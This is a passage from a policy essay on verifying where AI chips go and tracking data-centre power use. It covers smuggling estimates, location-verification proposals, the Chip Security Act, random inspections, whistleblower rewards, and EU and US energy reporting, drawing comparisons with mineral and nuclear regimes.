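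Detection also doesn't guarantee compliance. IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s, and the country later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. Azerbaijan similarly left the EITI when the EITI Board penalised it. For export controls, the mineral record is still more useful than the nuclear one in one respect, because the IAEA deals with governments and a limited number of licensed plants, whereas chips pass through private distributors and resellers who can hide behind new companies. Investigators of the mineral trade have spent years dealing with false entries at the start of the record, hidden owners and sellers who switch to a less demanding checker.

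## Which features would help to track AI chips?

Like ore smugglers, chip smugglers rely on false paperwork and short-lived companies. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country usually buys the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may contain anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000.

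Most of the features that extractive regimes use against this kind of fraud should work better on chips than on ore, because a chip can authenticate itself and the designer knows how many chips it sold. However, none of these features shows who is using a chip.

### Estimates and prosecutions

Outsiders see only the deals that reporters and prosecutors uncover, so every estimate of smuggling is rough. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could fill almost three clusters of the size that the Biden order required companies to report.

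A Financial Times investigation that Transformer cites found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China through Southeast Asian ports in three months. At $27,000 to $40,000 a chip, that is about 25,000 to 37,000 chips, or 100,000 to 150,000 a year at the same pace. This is close to the middle estimate, but the two figures cover different periods, and those three months may not have been typical.

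Another think tank's report, CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, cites a much larger number, over a million Nvidia chips reaching China through grey markets since October 2022. Nvidia had deliberately made these chips less powerful and could lawfully sell some of the models in China for part of that time, so the figure is little help in estimating how many of Nvidia's best chips were smuggled.

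Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips that went to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Vietnam Star reports that the US Justice Department investigated rings that had moved more than $160 million of Nvidia chips to China. At $27,000 each, that would be about 6,000 chips. In 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in that investigation. Members of the scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with a made-up brand's.

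### What a lawful sale requires

An exporter needs a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The buyer may also have to sign an end-use certificate stating who will use the chips, where and for what. Sellers are supposed to watch for warning signs, such as a data centre that can't show it has enough power and cooling to run the chips it has ordered.

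In January 2026 the department began to decide case by case whether to allow sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. It had previously presumed that it would refuse them. The exporter has to show that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s in China, according to Faisal.

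The laboratory test confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows. It takes place before they leave the country, so it can't show where they end up. The end-use certificate covers what happens later, but it is only a promise, and a shell company that plans to vanish loses nothing by signing it.

The US government tightened its rules again in November 2026. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers diversion unusually likely, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). A sales executive at an American server company told Martin that honest Malaysian customers who had already passed screening now faced a new layer of compliance, and worried about "vilifying an entire region". Buyers who left eastern Congo after 2010 also penalised honest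 miners, though a licence requirement is much milder than a boycott.

The November rule also covers renting out chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a data centre abroad needs a licence if it supplies companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. The US rules score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, and the limit equals about 750 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

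A limit of 750 chips is low enough to catch a modest cluster, but a Chinese developer could try to stay below it by renting 700 chips from each of several operators.

### A pinch point that profits from sales

Nvidia is a pinch point for AI chips much as smelters are for minerals, with the added advantage that buyers are queuing for its products. It has begun to use this power over neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that buy GPUs and rent them out. According to Faisal, neoclouds must now give Nvidia a list of their customers and the capacity each one needs before it will allocate them any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule.

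Other conditions apply to particular groups of buyers. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue from outside China. Providers in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to get official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

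On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. US officials can use the results in audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, probably at most a few per cent of the several million that Nvidia has sold. Its use has been voluntary until now, so smugglers have had no reason to sign up. Nvidia has not given a start date, said which chips are covered or explained what happens to a company that refuses (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

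A seller can impose such conditions much faster than a legislature can pass a law. It can also drop them just as quickly, and it loses revenue every time it turns a buyer away. ITSCI, the tagging scheme for Congolese ore, has the same conflict of interest because it depends on a levy on the ore it tags. Nvidia introduced its new conditions in the weeks around the Senate's questioning of Huang, so they are weak evidence of what the company would do without that pressure. Nvidia would also have less leverage over buyers if chips became easier to get or if buyers could turn to Huawei.

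### Finding the person behind the buyer

Nvidia's customer list gives only company names, so a subsidiary in Singapore or a newly formed company could still hide a barred buyer. Chip sellers could require buyers to declare their beneficial owners, as the EITI requires of companies. Suppose five new companies in three countries each order 800 chips, and none of the orders stands out on its own. Comparing their declarations may show that all five have the same beneficial owner, with 4,000 chips on order. Nvidia could compare declarations from its own customers, but a buyer could split its orders between Nvidia and AMD, so a regulator would need the declarations from both.

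The owner can also pay somebody else to sign the papers, and an ownership check will miss this unless it looks at where the money came from. Ownership checks therefore suit the new rule on renting better than they suit the resale of hardware. A neocloud's customer pays every month and has to keep its account open, whereas a shell company buying hardware needs to deceive the seller only once.

### An identity inside the chip

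The Texas smugglers changed the labels on their GPUs, much as ore smugglers refilled tagged sacks, but they could not change the chips inside. Modern data-centre GPUs contain a secret cryptographic key. The chip uses the key to sign a message, called an attestation, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip sent it. Nvidia already sells chips with this feature for commercial uses, such as proving to a cloud customer that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

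A chain of custody built on these keys would be much stronger than a logbook. When a distributor sold 500 chips, the buyer would have to switch them on and collect a signed message from each. The sale would enter the record only if all 500 identities matched those that left the factory. If some chips later turned up in Shenzhen, investigators could look up the last recorded buyer.

Relabelled chips remain a problem if nobody checks their cryptographic signatures. An official who opens a crate at a port sees labels and invoices, but has to power up the hardware to read a key. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia also limits the kind of attestation Fleet Intelligence relies on to its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, which excludes older models such as the H100.

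Someone with physical access to a chip and good laboratory equipment may also be able to extract its key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by its physical characteristics instead. Manufacturing leaves slight differences between chips of the same model, and these are harder to copy than a key. Their method recognised previously measured chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A regulator would need to know whether it also works on hundreds of thousands of chips that are several years old and running at different temperatures.

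### Timing a chip's reply

Knowing a chip's identity isn't enough to locate it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early IAPS paper, compared several ways to locate chips and judged timed signals the most promising. Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls.

A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends a message to the chip. The chip sends back a signed reply, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal can't have travelled more than 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server.

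Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a round trip to a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A chip that replies within 4 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen. A smuggler can't get around this by relaying the message to China, because the extra distance adds time.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because network traffic may have delayed it or the chip may be further away. To find out which, someone would have to send more signals, try other servers or visit the site. The nearest server must also be fairly close to the chip. Otherwise, even if the chip is where its owner says it is, its reply will leave most of Asia as a possible location.

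IAPS estimated that good coverage would need 100 to 500 servers, each costing about $25,000 a year, for an annual total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million. For a million exported chips, this is at most $12.50 per chip a year. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s using ordinary servers rented from Google, so a regulator might not have to install many of its own.

Location tracking would be accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported by Voltgrid News. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, which is what export officers mostly care about. It would be much less useful for a treaty that allowed chips in one data centre and banned them in another nearby.

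Smugglers could evade location checks in at least two ways. They could extract a chip's key and load it onto a cheap computer in Malaysia, which would respond to the checks while the chip works in China. Hardware fingerprints are meant to prevent this. Smugglers could also keep the chip offline, as many honest owners of secure data centres do. A rule would have to require an in-person inspection of any chip that doesn't respond, or smugglers would disconnect their chips to avoid the checks.

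The method also doesn't show who is renting the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to rely on location alone, but a weaker reason to reject location checks altogether, since the November rule on renting can work only if the chips are in the data centre where the operator says they are.

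### Three options in the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to a forbidden country. The bill lets the department choose the method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations, which are just signed statements, and signals from the chip.

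| Option | What it establishes | How a smuggler could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | An inspector saw these chips in this building on this day | Bring the chips back before a visit the owner expects |
| Company attestation | The company says that the chips are there | Lie, then close the company |
| Timed signal | Something holding the chip's key is within a certain distance | Extract the key, or keep the chip offline |

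Experience with conflict minerals suggests that company attestations may not be a reliable way to track chips. American companies have filed conflict minerals reports for more than a decade but can say little about where their metal came from. If the Commerce Department let exporters comply by collecting signed statements from foreign buyers, the act would add little to the end-use certificates that smugglers already sign.

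*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the relevant clauses. This version would require a security mechanism within a year of enactment, instead of the original 180 days. Within the same year, the Commerce Department would have to write a rule requiring companies to report signs of tampering and chips whose location they could not confirm. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, but the bill now says it "may" require them, not "shall". Stronger mechanisms could therefore take four years to be required, or never be required at all.

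The committee's text also allows, but doesn't require, the department to record the location and end user of every exported chip. Rehman argues that the text should require this, and the mineral schemes support that view. ITSCI recorded tags and production estimates but kept the estimates from the officials who could have compared the two. If the department requires signals but keeps no central record, nobody might be able to add up the total, even if each company can account for its own chips.

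### Arguments over cost and trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chipmakers, opposed the bill. In July 2025, it and other industry groups asked the House to begin with a full review of whether the technology works and what standards it needs, Transformer reports. The groups called the tracking requirements burdensome and warned that the rules could cost too much without stopping smuggling. In March 2026, the association described the bill's mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

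The case against requiring tracking features has some force. A prototype on a few H100s doesn't show that the method will work on every model from every maker, on poor networks, or against people with a strong reason to defeat it. Major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. Foreign customers may also prefer chips that don't report to the US government. Huawei's chips are less powerful than Nvidia's, but a government that distrusts the United States might accept that, and American rules would then cover fewer chips.

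Supporters reply that chipmakers don't need to redesign anything. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute who used to write firmware at Intel, says that Nvidia's documents show the key is already in its processors. Nvidia would need to update its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, but Petrie told AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that this would not be much work. IAPS researchers estimated that the update would cost under $1 million and that the whole system might take as little as six months. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for the act, adds that owners of data centres with no internet connection could choose on-site audits instead.

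Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private than its trade association was in public. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had said they could implement the measures. Newsroom America reports that he remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, Foster has an interest in the bill, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia's 30 November announcement about Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable. The association's doubts could also be partly right, because it speaks for companies whose chips may lack Nvidia's features.

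The harder dispute is about trust. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it described as serious security issues with the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Schneier (2025) notes in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* that the regulator claimed American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any kill switch or backdoor. Transformer points out that timing a signed reply requires neither and doesn't expose the data a chip is processing.

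CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* goes further and says the act forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that the act may not be read as requiring them, so a company could still add one and a later Congress could still demand one. Foster already plans a bill that would make advanced GPUs check for a licence before they can connect. It is not unreasonable for a foreign buyer to expect location checks to lead to off switches, even though the two are different technologies.

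By early December 2026 the bill's prospects had improved. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with bills restricting sales of Blackwell chips and chipmaking machines. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. House Republicans then published the negotiated text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December.

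According to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), the text would write the 50% cap on chips for China into law. It would also require the department to refuse licences to export the most advanced chips to companies based or registered in China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea and other countries of concern. The report, dated 9 December, doesn't mention location checks, so it leaves open whether the Chip Security Act survived the negotiations. Both chambers would still have to pass the text, and the president would have to sign it. The cap and refusals apply to declared sales, so if Congress passed them without location checks, smuggling would remain possible and probably become more profitable.

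### Fifty thousand missing chips

Signals and custody records would let a regulator draw up the kind of material balance that nuclear inspectors use. If designers made 1,000,000 chips in a year, owners proved that they had scrapped 10,000, and signals or visits confirmed the location of 940,000, then 50,000 would be unaccounted for.

1,000,000 − 10,000 − 940,000 = 50,000

So 50,000 chips, 5% of the year's total, are unaccounted for. They weren't necessarily all smuggled, since some may be on ships, in warehouses or in secure sites that no inspector has reached yet, and others may be broken and awaiting repair. But if they were all H100s, they would be just enough for one cluster at the Biden order's threshold.

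The regulator can learn more by breaking the total down by seller, as an EITI administrator does with payments.

| Sold through | Made | Scrapped | Confirmed | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to large cloud companies | 700,000 | 7,000 | 690,000 | 3,000 |
| Distributor A | 200,000 | 2,000 | 190,000 | 8,000 |
| Distributor B | 100,000 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 39,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 940,000 | 50,000 |

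Distributor B handled a tenth of the chips but almost four-fifths of the missing ones. It may have a good explanation, such as a big customer whose data centre is not yet open, but the regulator now knows whom to ask. At the invented Tembo mine, only ITSCI had all the figures needed for the calculation.

The balance is accurate only if its entries are. If distributor A had reported 5,000 working chips as scrap, the balance would understate the number of missing chips, so the regulator needs proof of destruction that includes each chip's identity. A smuggler with extracted keys could make chips in China count as confirmed in Malaysia. The balance also leaves out chips that were never recorded in it, such as Huawei's.

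### Inspections that nobody expects

The auditors who passed eight smelters handling Rwandan coltan relied on paper records. Chip inspectors have an easier job because the chips should still be where their owner says they are. If chips meant for Malaysia were smuggled to Shenzhen, an inspector could detect this without finding them, because the racks in Malaysia would be empty or hold chips with the wrong identities.

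Rehman's main complaint about the Chip Security Act is that it calls for "periodic" audits, which could mean a visit every January. An owner who knows the date can borrow diverted chips back for a day. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at random or at short notice to prevent this kind of deception.

Random visits also let a small agency cover a large number of sites. Suppose 5% of the sites on a long list have diverted some of their chips. Each randomly chosen visit has a 95% chance of landing on an honest site. The chance that all of 20 visits do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%, so the chance of finding at least one diversion is:

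1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

With 45 visits, it rises to about 90%. The number of sites hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number of visits. This suits the Commerce Department's export bureau, which Transformer describes as extremely short of resources.

The calculation assumes that an inspector who visits a dishonest site always notices the cheating. If inspectors miss it half the time, 45 visits give a 68% chance of finding any, and the agency needs 91 visits for a 90% chance. The agency also needs more visits if cheating is rarer. If only 1% of sites have diverted chips, 45 perfect inspections give a 36% chance of finding at least one of those sites, and a 90% chance takes 230 inspections.

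Finding one diversion also leaves most of the others in place. If 100 of 2,000 listed sites were diverting chips, 45 random visits would find two or three of them on average. The inspections would protect the rest of the system only if the penalty were heavy enough to deter the owners who were not caught. The agency can improve its odds by sending most inspectors to sites where the balance shows a gap or chips have stopped responding, and choosing the remaining sites at random so that any site could be inspected.

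Inspectors of AI chips would be more independent if they reported to the regulator and neither the seller nor the owner could choose them. Nvidia says it will continue its own checks at customers' sites after delivery. Those visits are useful, but a seller that finds its chips missing has to report a good customer and perhaps admit that it should not have made the sale. Smelters that pay for their own audits create a similar conflict of interest.

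### Paying people who know

Some of the best evidence on Congolese ore came from traders, smugglers and officials who talked to Global Witness without reward and usually anonymously. The chip trade has insiders too, such as warehouse staff who change labels, freight agents who book onward flights and technicians who notice that a data centre never opened.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their information leads to a large enough penalty for breaking export rules. The SEC has run a similar programme for securities fraud since the Dodd-Frank Act. That law also created the payment and conflict minerals rules, but neither came with its own rewards.

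Rewards for informants could be large, because the maximum civil fine for an export violation is usually twice the value of the sale. Suppose a distributor illegally resells 1,000 chips at $40,000 each. The fine for this $40 million sale could reach $80 million, and the informant could receive between $8 million and $24 million. If the distributor could have sold the same chips lawfully for $27,000 each, it gained $13 million by breaking the law. An employee might then earn more by reporting the sale than the company gained from it, and the company would have to worry that anyone who handled the paperwork might report it.

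Rewards for insiders can expose evasion that signals and inspections miss, since an insider may know that the owner has copied a key or knows when inspectors are coming. But American law can do little to protect a clerk in Malaysia or Shenzhen from retaliation, and the promise of millions will attract weak and malicious tips that the same short-staffed bureau has to sort through.

The biggest weakness is that informants are paid only out of money the government collects, and a closed shell company has nothing to pay. Informants have much more to gain from exposing a distributor or server maker with real assets. A rule making those firms responsible for any chip they sold and can't account for would therefore give their employees more reason to come forward.

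## Which features would help to track data-centre capacity and energy?

A data centre that draws as much electricity as a city is much harder to hide than a crate of chips, and most AI chips end up in such buildings. People who live nearby care how much power and water they use. Governments in Europe and the United States have begun to collect figures on both, but mostly plan to publish only totals. The best public numbers for individual sites come from outsiders who study satellite images.

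### Europe's confidential database

In 2023 the EU revised its Energy Efficiency Directive to make data centres report every year. The rule covers sites whose installed computing equipment demands more than 500 kilowatts, according to EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data-centre trade association. About 350 H100s would be enough to reach that threshold. Operators must report on energy and sustainability, computing equipment and data traffic by 15 May for the previous calendar year.

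About 770 facilities, roughly 36% of those eligible, took part in the first round, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The 87% figure therefore covers only the facilities that took part. If the other eligible facilities were similar in size but got half their energy from renewables, the share across all eligible facilities would be about 63%.

The European Commission publishes the results in aggregate on a dashboard. A clause in its detailed 2024 rules makes each site's figures confidential, even if somebody requests them under the EU's access-to-documents law or the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, reported that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had asked for the clause. AlgorithmWatch's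 *Copy, paste, govern* prints Microsoft's text beside the Commission's, and the two are nearly identical. The barristers at Landmark Chambers point out that the Commission also ran a technical study lasting more than a year and consulted far more widely than those two organisations.

In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause unlawful and urged the Commission to scrap it (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

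On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted a labelling scheme that grades larger data centres from A to G on energy and water efficiency, according to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*. Parliament and the Council then had two months to respond. The Commission is also consulting on minimum standards until 14 December and plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027 (Nordqvist (2026), *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards*).

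An efficiency grade for a data centre resembles a restaurant hygiene grade, but it measures something few residents are asking about. The usual measure of energy efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site with 500 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.1 needs 550 MW at full load. A site with 10 MW of equipment and a PUE of 1.5 needs 15 MW. The larger site would earn the better efficiency grade while putting almost 37 times the load on the local grid.

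PUE also does not measure how much useful work the computers do with their electricity, so a hall full of idle servers can score well. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the draft label for leaving out the efficiency of the computing equipment. The industry has a different objection, stated in the title of CCIA's *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026). The geographic objection has some merit, because a data centre in southern Spain needs more cooling than one in Finland.

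### American surveys and registers

The United States has no measured total for the electricity its data centres use. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates it from equipment shipments and models of how much power each device uses. The report projects that data centres will use 11.8% of American electricity in 2030, with scenarios ranging from 9.5% to 15.3%.

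The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, has tried to replace such models with reports from operators. In 2024 it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, who also run large data centres. It stopped after two mining companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive (Kearney, Reuters). In March 2026 it started voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked each to describe at least one data centre, so a company with twenty sites could report only its best one (EIA, 2026).

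On 27 November the EIA proposed an annual national survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every site designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. The EIA expects 1,400 responses a year and estimates that each would take under nine hours and cost about $830. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be far below the hundreds of thousands of dollars per company that payment reports and conflict minerals filings were said to cost.

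In April the agency told two senators that it planned a mandatory survey, according to Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), but its November notice does not settle whether companies must answer. If they don't have to, many may not. Fewer than a third of companies replied to a Texas state survey of water use, according to Martinez (2026), in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*. Europe's response rate was only slightly better, at 36%, even though companies there had a legal duty to report, so a mandatory survey will also need someone to follow up with companies that don't reply.

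Other American bodies are collecting figures from power suppliers. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, requires the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its electricity survey. Federal regulators have approved a plan for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads, including on the PJM grid, which serves much of the eastern United States (商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026)).

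| Source | Who supplies the figures | Smallest site covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU database | Operators | 500 kilowatts |
| Proposed EIA survey | Operators | 1 MW |
| US large-load register | Utilities | 50 MW |
| Epoch AI's rankings | Outside researchers | About 100 MW when complete; lower outside the US |

Companies also publish some figures voluntarily. Google reported an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, but residents can't tell from that average how efficient their local data centre is. Crusoe, which builds data centres, gave more useful figures for its site in Abilene, Texas, including its power capacity and number of chips. The most detailed figures for any giant site come from the prospectus that SpaceX published when it sold shares to the public. Like the mine-safety records that American companies had to include in their financial reports, those figures appeared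 in a document that investors read and that securities law regulates.

### Counting cooling fans from space

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by IT power, the electrical power of the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. In November 2026 the largest was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which had led in September, was second at 946 MW, and Abilene was third at 824 MW.

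Epoch AI's researchers begin with news reports, permits and images of freshly cleared land. From above, a data centre looks like a warehouse, apart from its cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. The researchers count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and use that to estimate how much power the computers draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a test at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska. Based on seven cooling towers with two large fans each, the estimated cooling capacity was 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit.

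At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, the researchers first mistook one kind of cooler for another and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the method doesn't work on them. Epoch AI checks its estimates against permits, which show the size of backup generators and gas turbines, but some local governments don't put permits online.

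About 80% of the estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For New Carlisle, that means a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW. The ranges for the top three sites overlap heavily, so their order could easily be wrong. The database also covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing power, though that share could be from 30% to 79%.

Even so, unlike reporting laws, satellites don't need the operator's cooperation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that Huawei's Horinger site in China is about 7% of the size of Colossus 2, a figure that neither the European database nor an American survey could have produced.

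Images are also more up to date than annual reports. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a pace that more than triples it in a year. Colossus 2 had about 239 MW of IT power at the end of 2025, 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June. If it had been in Europe, its report for 2025 would have been due on 15 May 2026 and would have shown about a quarter of the IT power it had in June.

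Grid-connection records show planned capacity further ahead but often overstate what gets built, because developers ask for more power than they need or apply to several utilities at once. Dutch data centres use only about a third of the grid capacity they have reserved, according to research cited in SOMO's *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*. The US energy department wants PJM to be able to track continuously whether a project starts up, shrinks or is abandoned, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026). Without that information, a connection register would include projects that are never built, just as a list of mining licences can include mines that are never dug.

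### From megawatts to chips

Dividing a site's IT power by the power each installed chip needs gives a rough chip count. The per-chip figure has to include a share of the server, its memory and its networking as well as the chip itself. For the 946 MW at Colossus 2, two plausible assumptions give very different answers:

946,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 676,000 chips

946,000 kW ÷ 2.0 kW = 473,000 chips

The lower assumption suits older hardware. A machine with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or about 1.3 kW per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for the other computing equipment in the building, bringing the total to about 1.45 kW per chip. Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips, which need more power but do more computation.

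Figures in SpaceX's prospectus can be used to check estimates of power per chip. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes them for three batches of 110,000, 110,000 and at least 220,000 chips, with servers drawing at least 830 MW in total. That is about 1.9 kW for each of 440,000 chips, or 2.15 kW after adding 14%. Dividing total power by 1.4 kW per chip would therefore overstate the number of chips by more than half, while dividing by 2.0 kW would overstate it by about 7%.

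The check isn't fully independent. Epoch AI seems to have derived the 946 MW from the same company figures, so dividing it by 2.15 was bound to give 440,000. The equipment outside the building provides a better test. The cooling units could support about 850 MW of computing, and the power supply about 900 MW. Both estimates are within about 10% of the company's figures, which is good evidence that SpaceX didn't invent them.

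At a site with 440,000 chips, an error of 10% still amounts to 44,000 chips, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100. Together they would make a cluster twice the size of the Biden order's reporting threshold. For a site of the same apparent size with no company figures, the usual error factor of 1.4 would give a range from about 314,000 to 616,000 chips, even if an analyst knew the chip model. Satellites can therefore reveal a large undeclared site, but they can't show that a distributor diverted a few thousand chips from a known one. Detecting that requires a register with chip identities and inspections.

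Power figures don't show what the chips are doing either. A chip can draw much the same power whether it is training a model, answering customers' questions or running a weather forecast. Epoch AI lists three users of Colossus 2: SpaceX's own AI business, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. At peak speed the whole site could perform 10^26 operations, the Biden order's threshold for reporting a model, in about 13 hours. Any of the three might therefore train such a model if it had enough of the site, but a year's electricity bill can't show which of them did.

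### Two reports on one building

Electricity is better suited than ore to the EITI's method of reconciliation because a utility meters and sells it. The data-centre operator and the utility can each report the same quantity without relying on the other's records.

Suppose an invented data centre called Millbrook gets some of its power from the grid and some from its own gas turbines.

| Millbrook, one year | Electricity |
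|---|---|
| Utility's report of power delivered | 600 GWh |
| Turbine output, from fuel records held by the air-quality regulator | 150 GWh |
| Total supply | 750 GWh |
| Operator's report of power used | 700 GWh |
| Gap | 50 GWh |

The gap of 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh) equals an average of 5.7 MW over the year. If Millbrook's PUE is 1.3, about 4.4 MW of that would reach the computing equipment, enough to run 2,000 chips at 2.15 kW each. A regulator could ask whether the operator left out a hall that it rents to somebody else, or whether the utility's meter also serves the warehouse next door.

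The third source matters because a comparison with the utility alone would miss power that a site generates itself. Epoch AI notes that the developer of Colossus 2 put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. A regulator in Tennessee would see the grid connection, while a regulator in Mississippi would see the turbines.

The figures also have to cover a single site, because in a company-wide total an overstatement elsewhere could cancel out the gap at Millbrook, just as errors can cancel out in a national EITI total.

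The United States may soon collect data for both sides of this comparison, from operators on Form EIA-872 and from utilities on Form 861 and the large-load register. However, the EIA plans to collect the operators' answers under a federal law that limits their use to statistical purposes. Its statisticians could notice a gap at Millbrook, but they couldn't pass the name to an export officer or an AI regulator, so a compute regulator would need its own reporting requirement. The protection still makes sense for a survey meant to improve forecasts, because it encourages honest answers.

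A deal can be bad even when both sides' reports match, as with the invented gold company Hillside. Suppose Millbrook's operator uses 600 GWh of grid power a year and pays 5 cents a kilowatt-hour when other industrial customers pay 8. The discount is worth $18 million a year, and other customers may be covering it. The utility and the operator would both report the 600 GWh truthfully, but residents would need the power contract to find the discount, just as Congolese analysts needed the oil contracts.

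Ownership is also hard to trace because developers often apply for land and permits through obscure companies. Google, for example, came to The Dalles, Oregon, as Design LLC. Users can be hard to identify too. Epoch AI says that even after a thorough study it sometimes can't tell who uses a site, because rental deals are often secret. A report for each site should therefore name the beneficial owner of the building, the owner of the chips and the main users.

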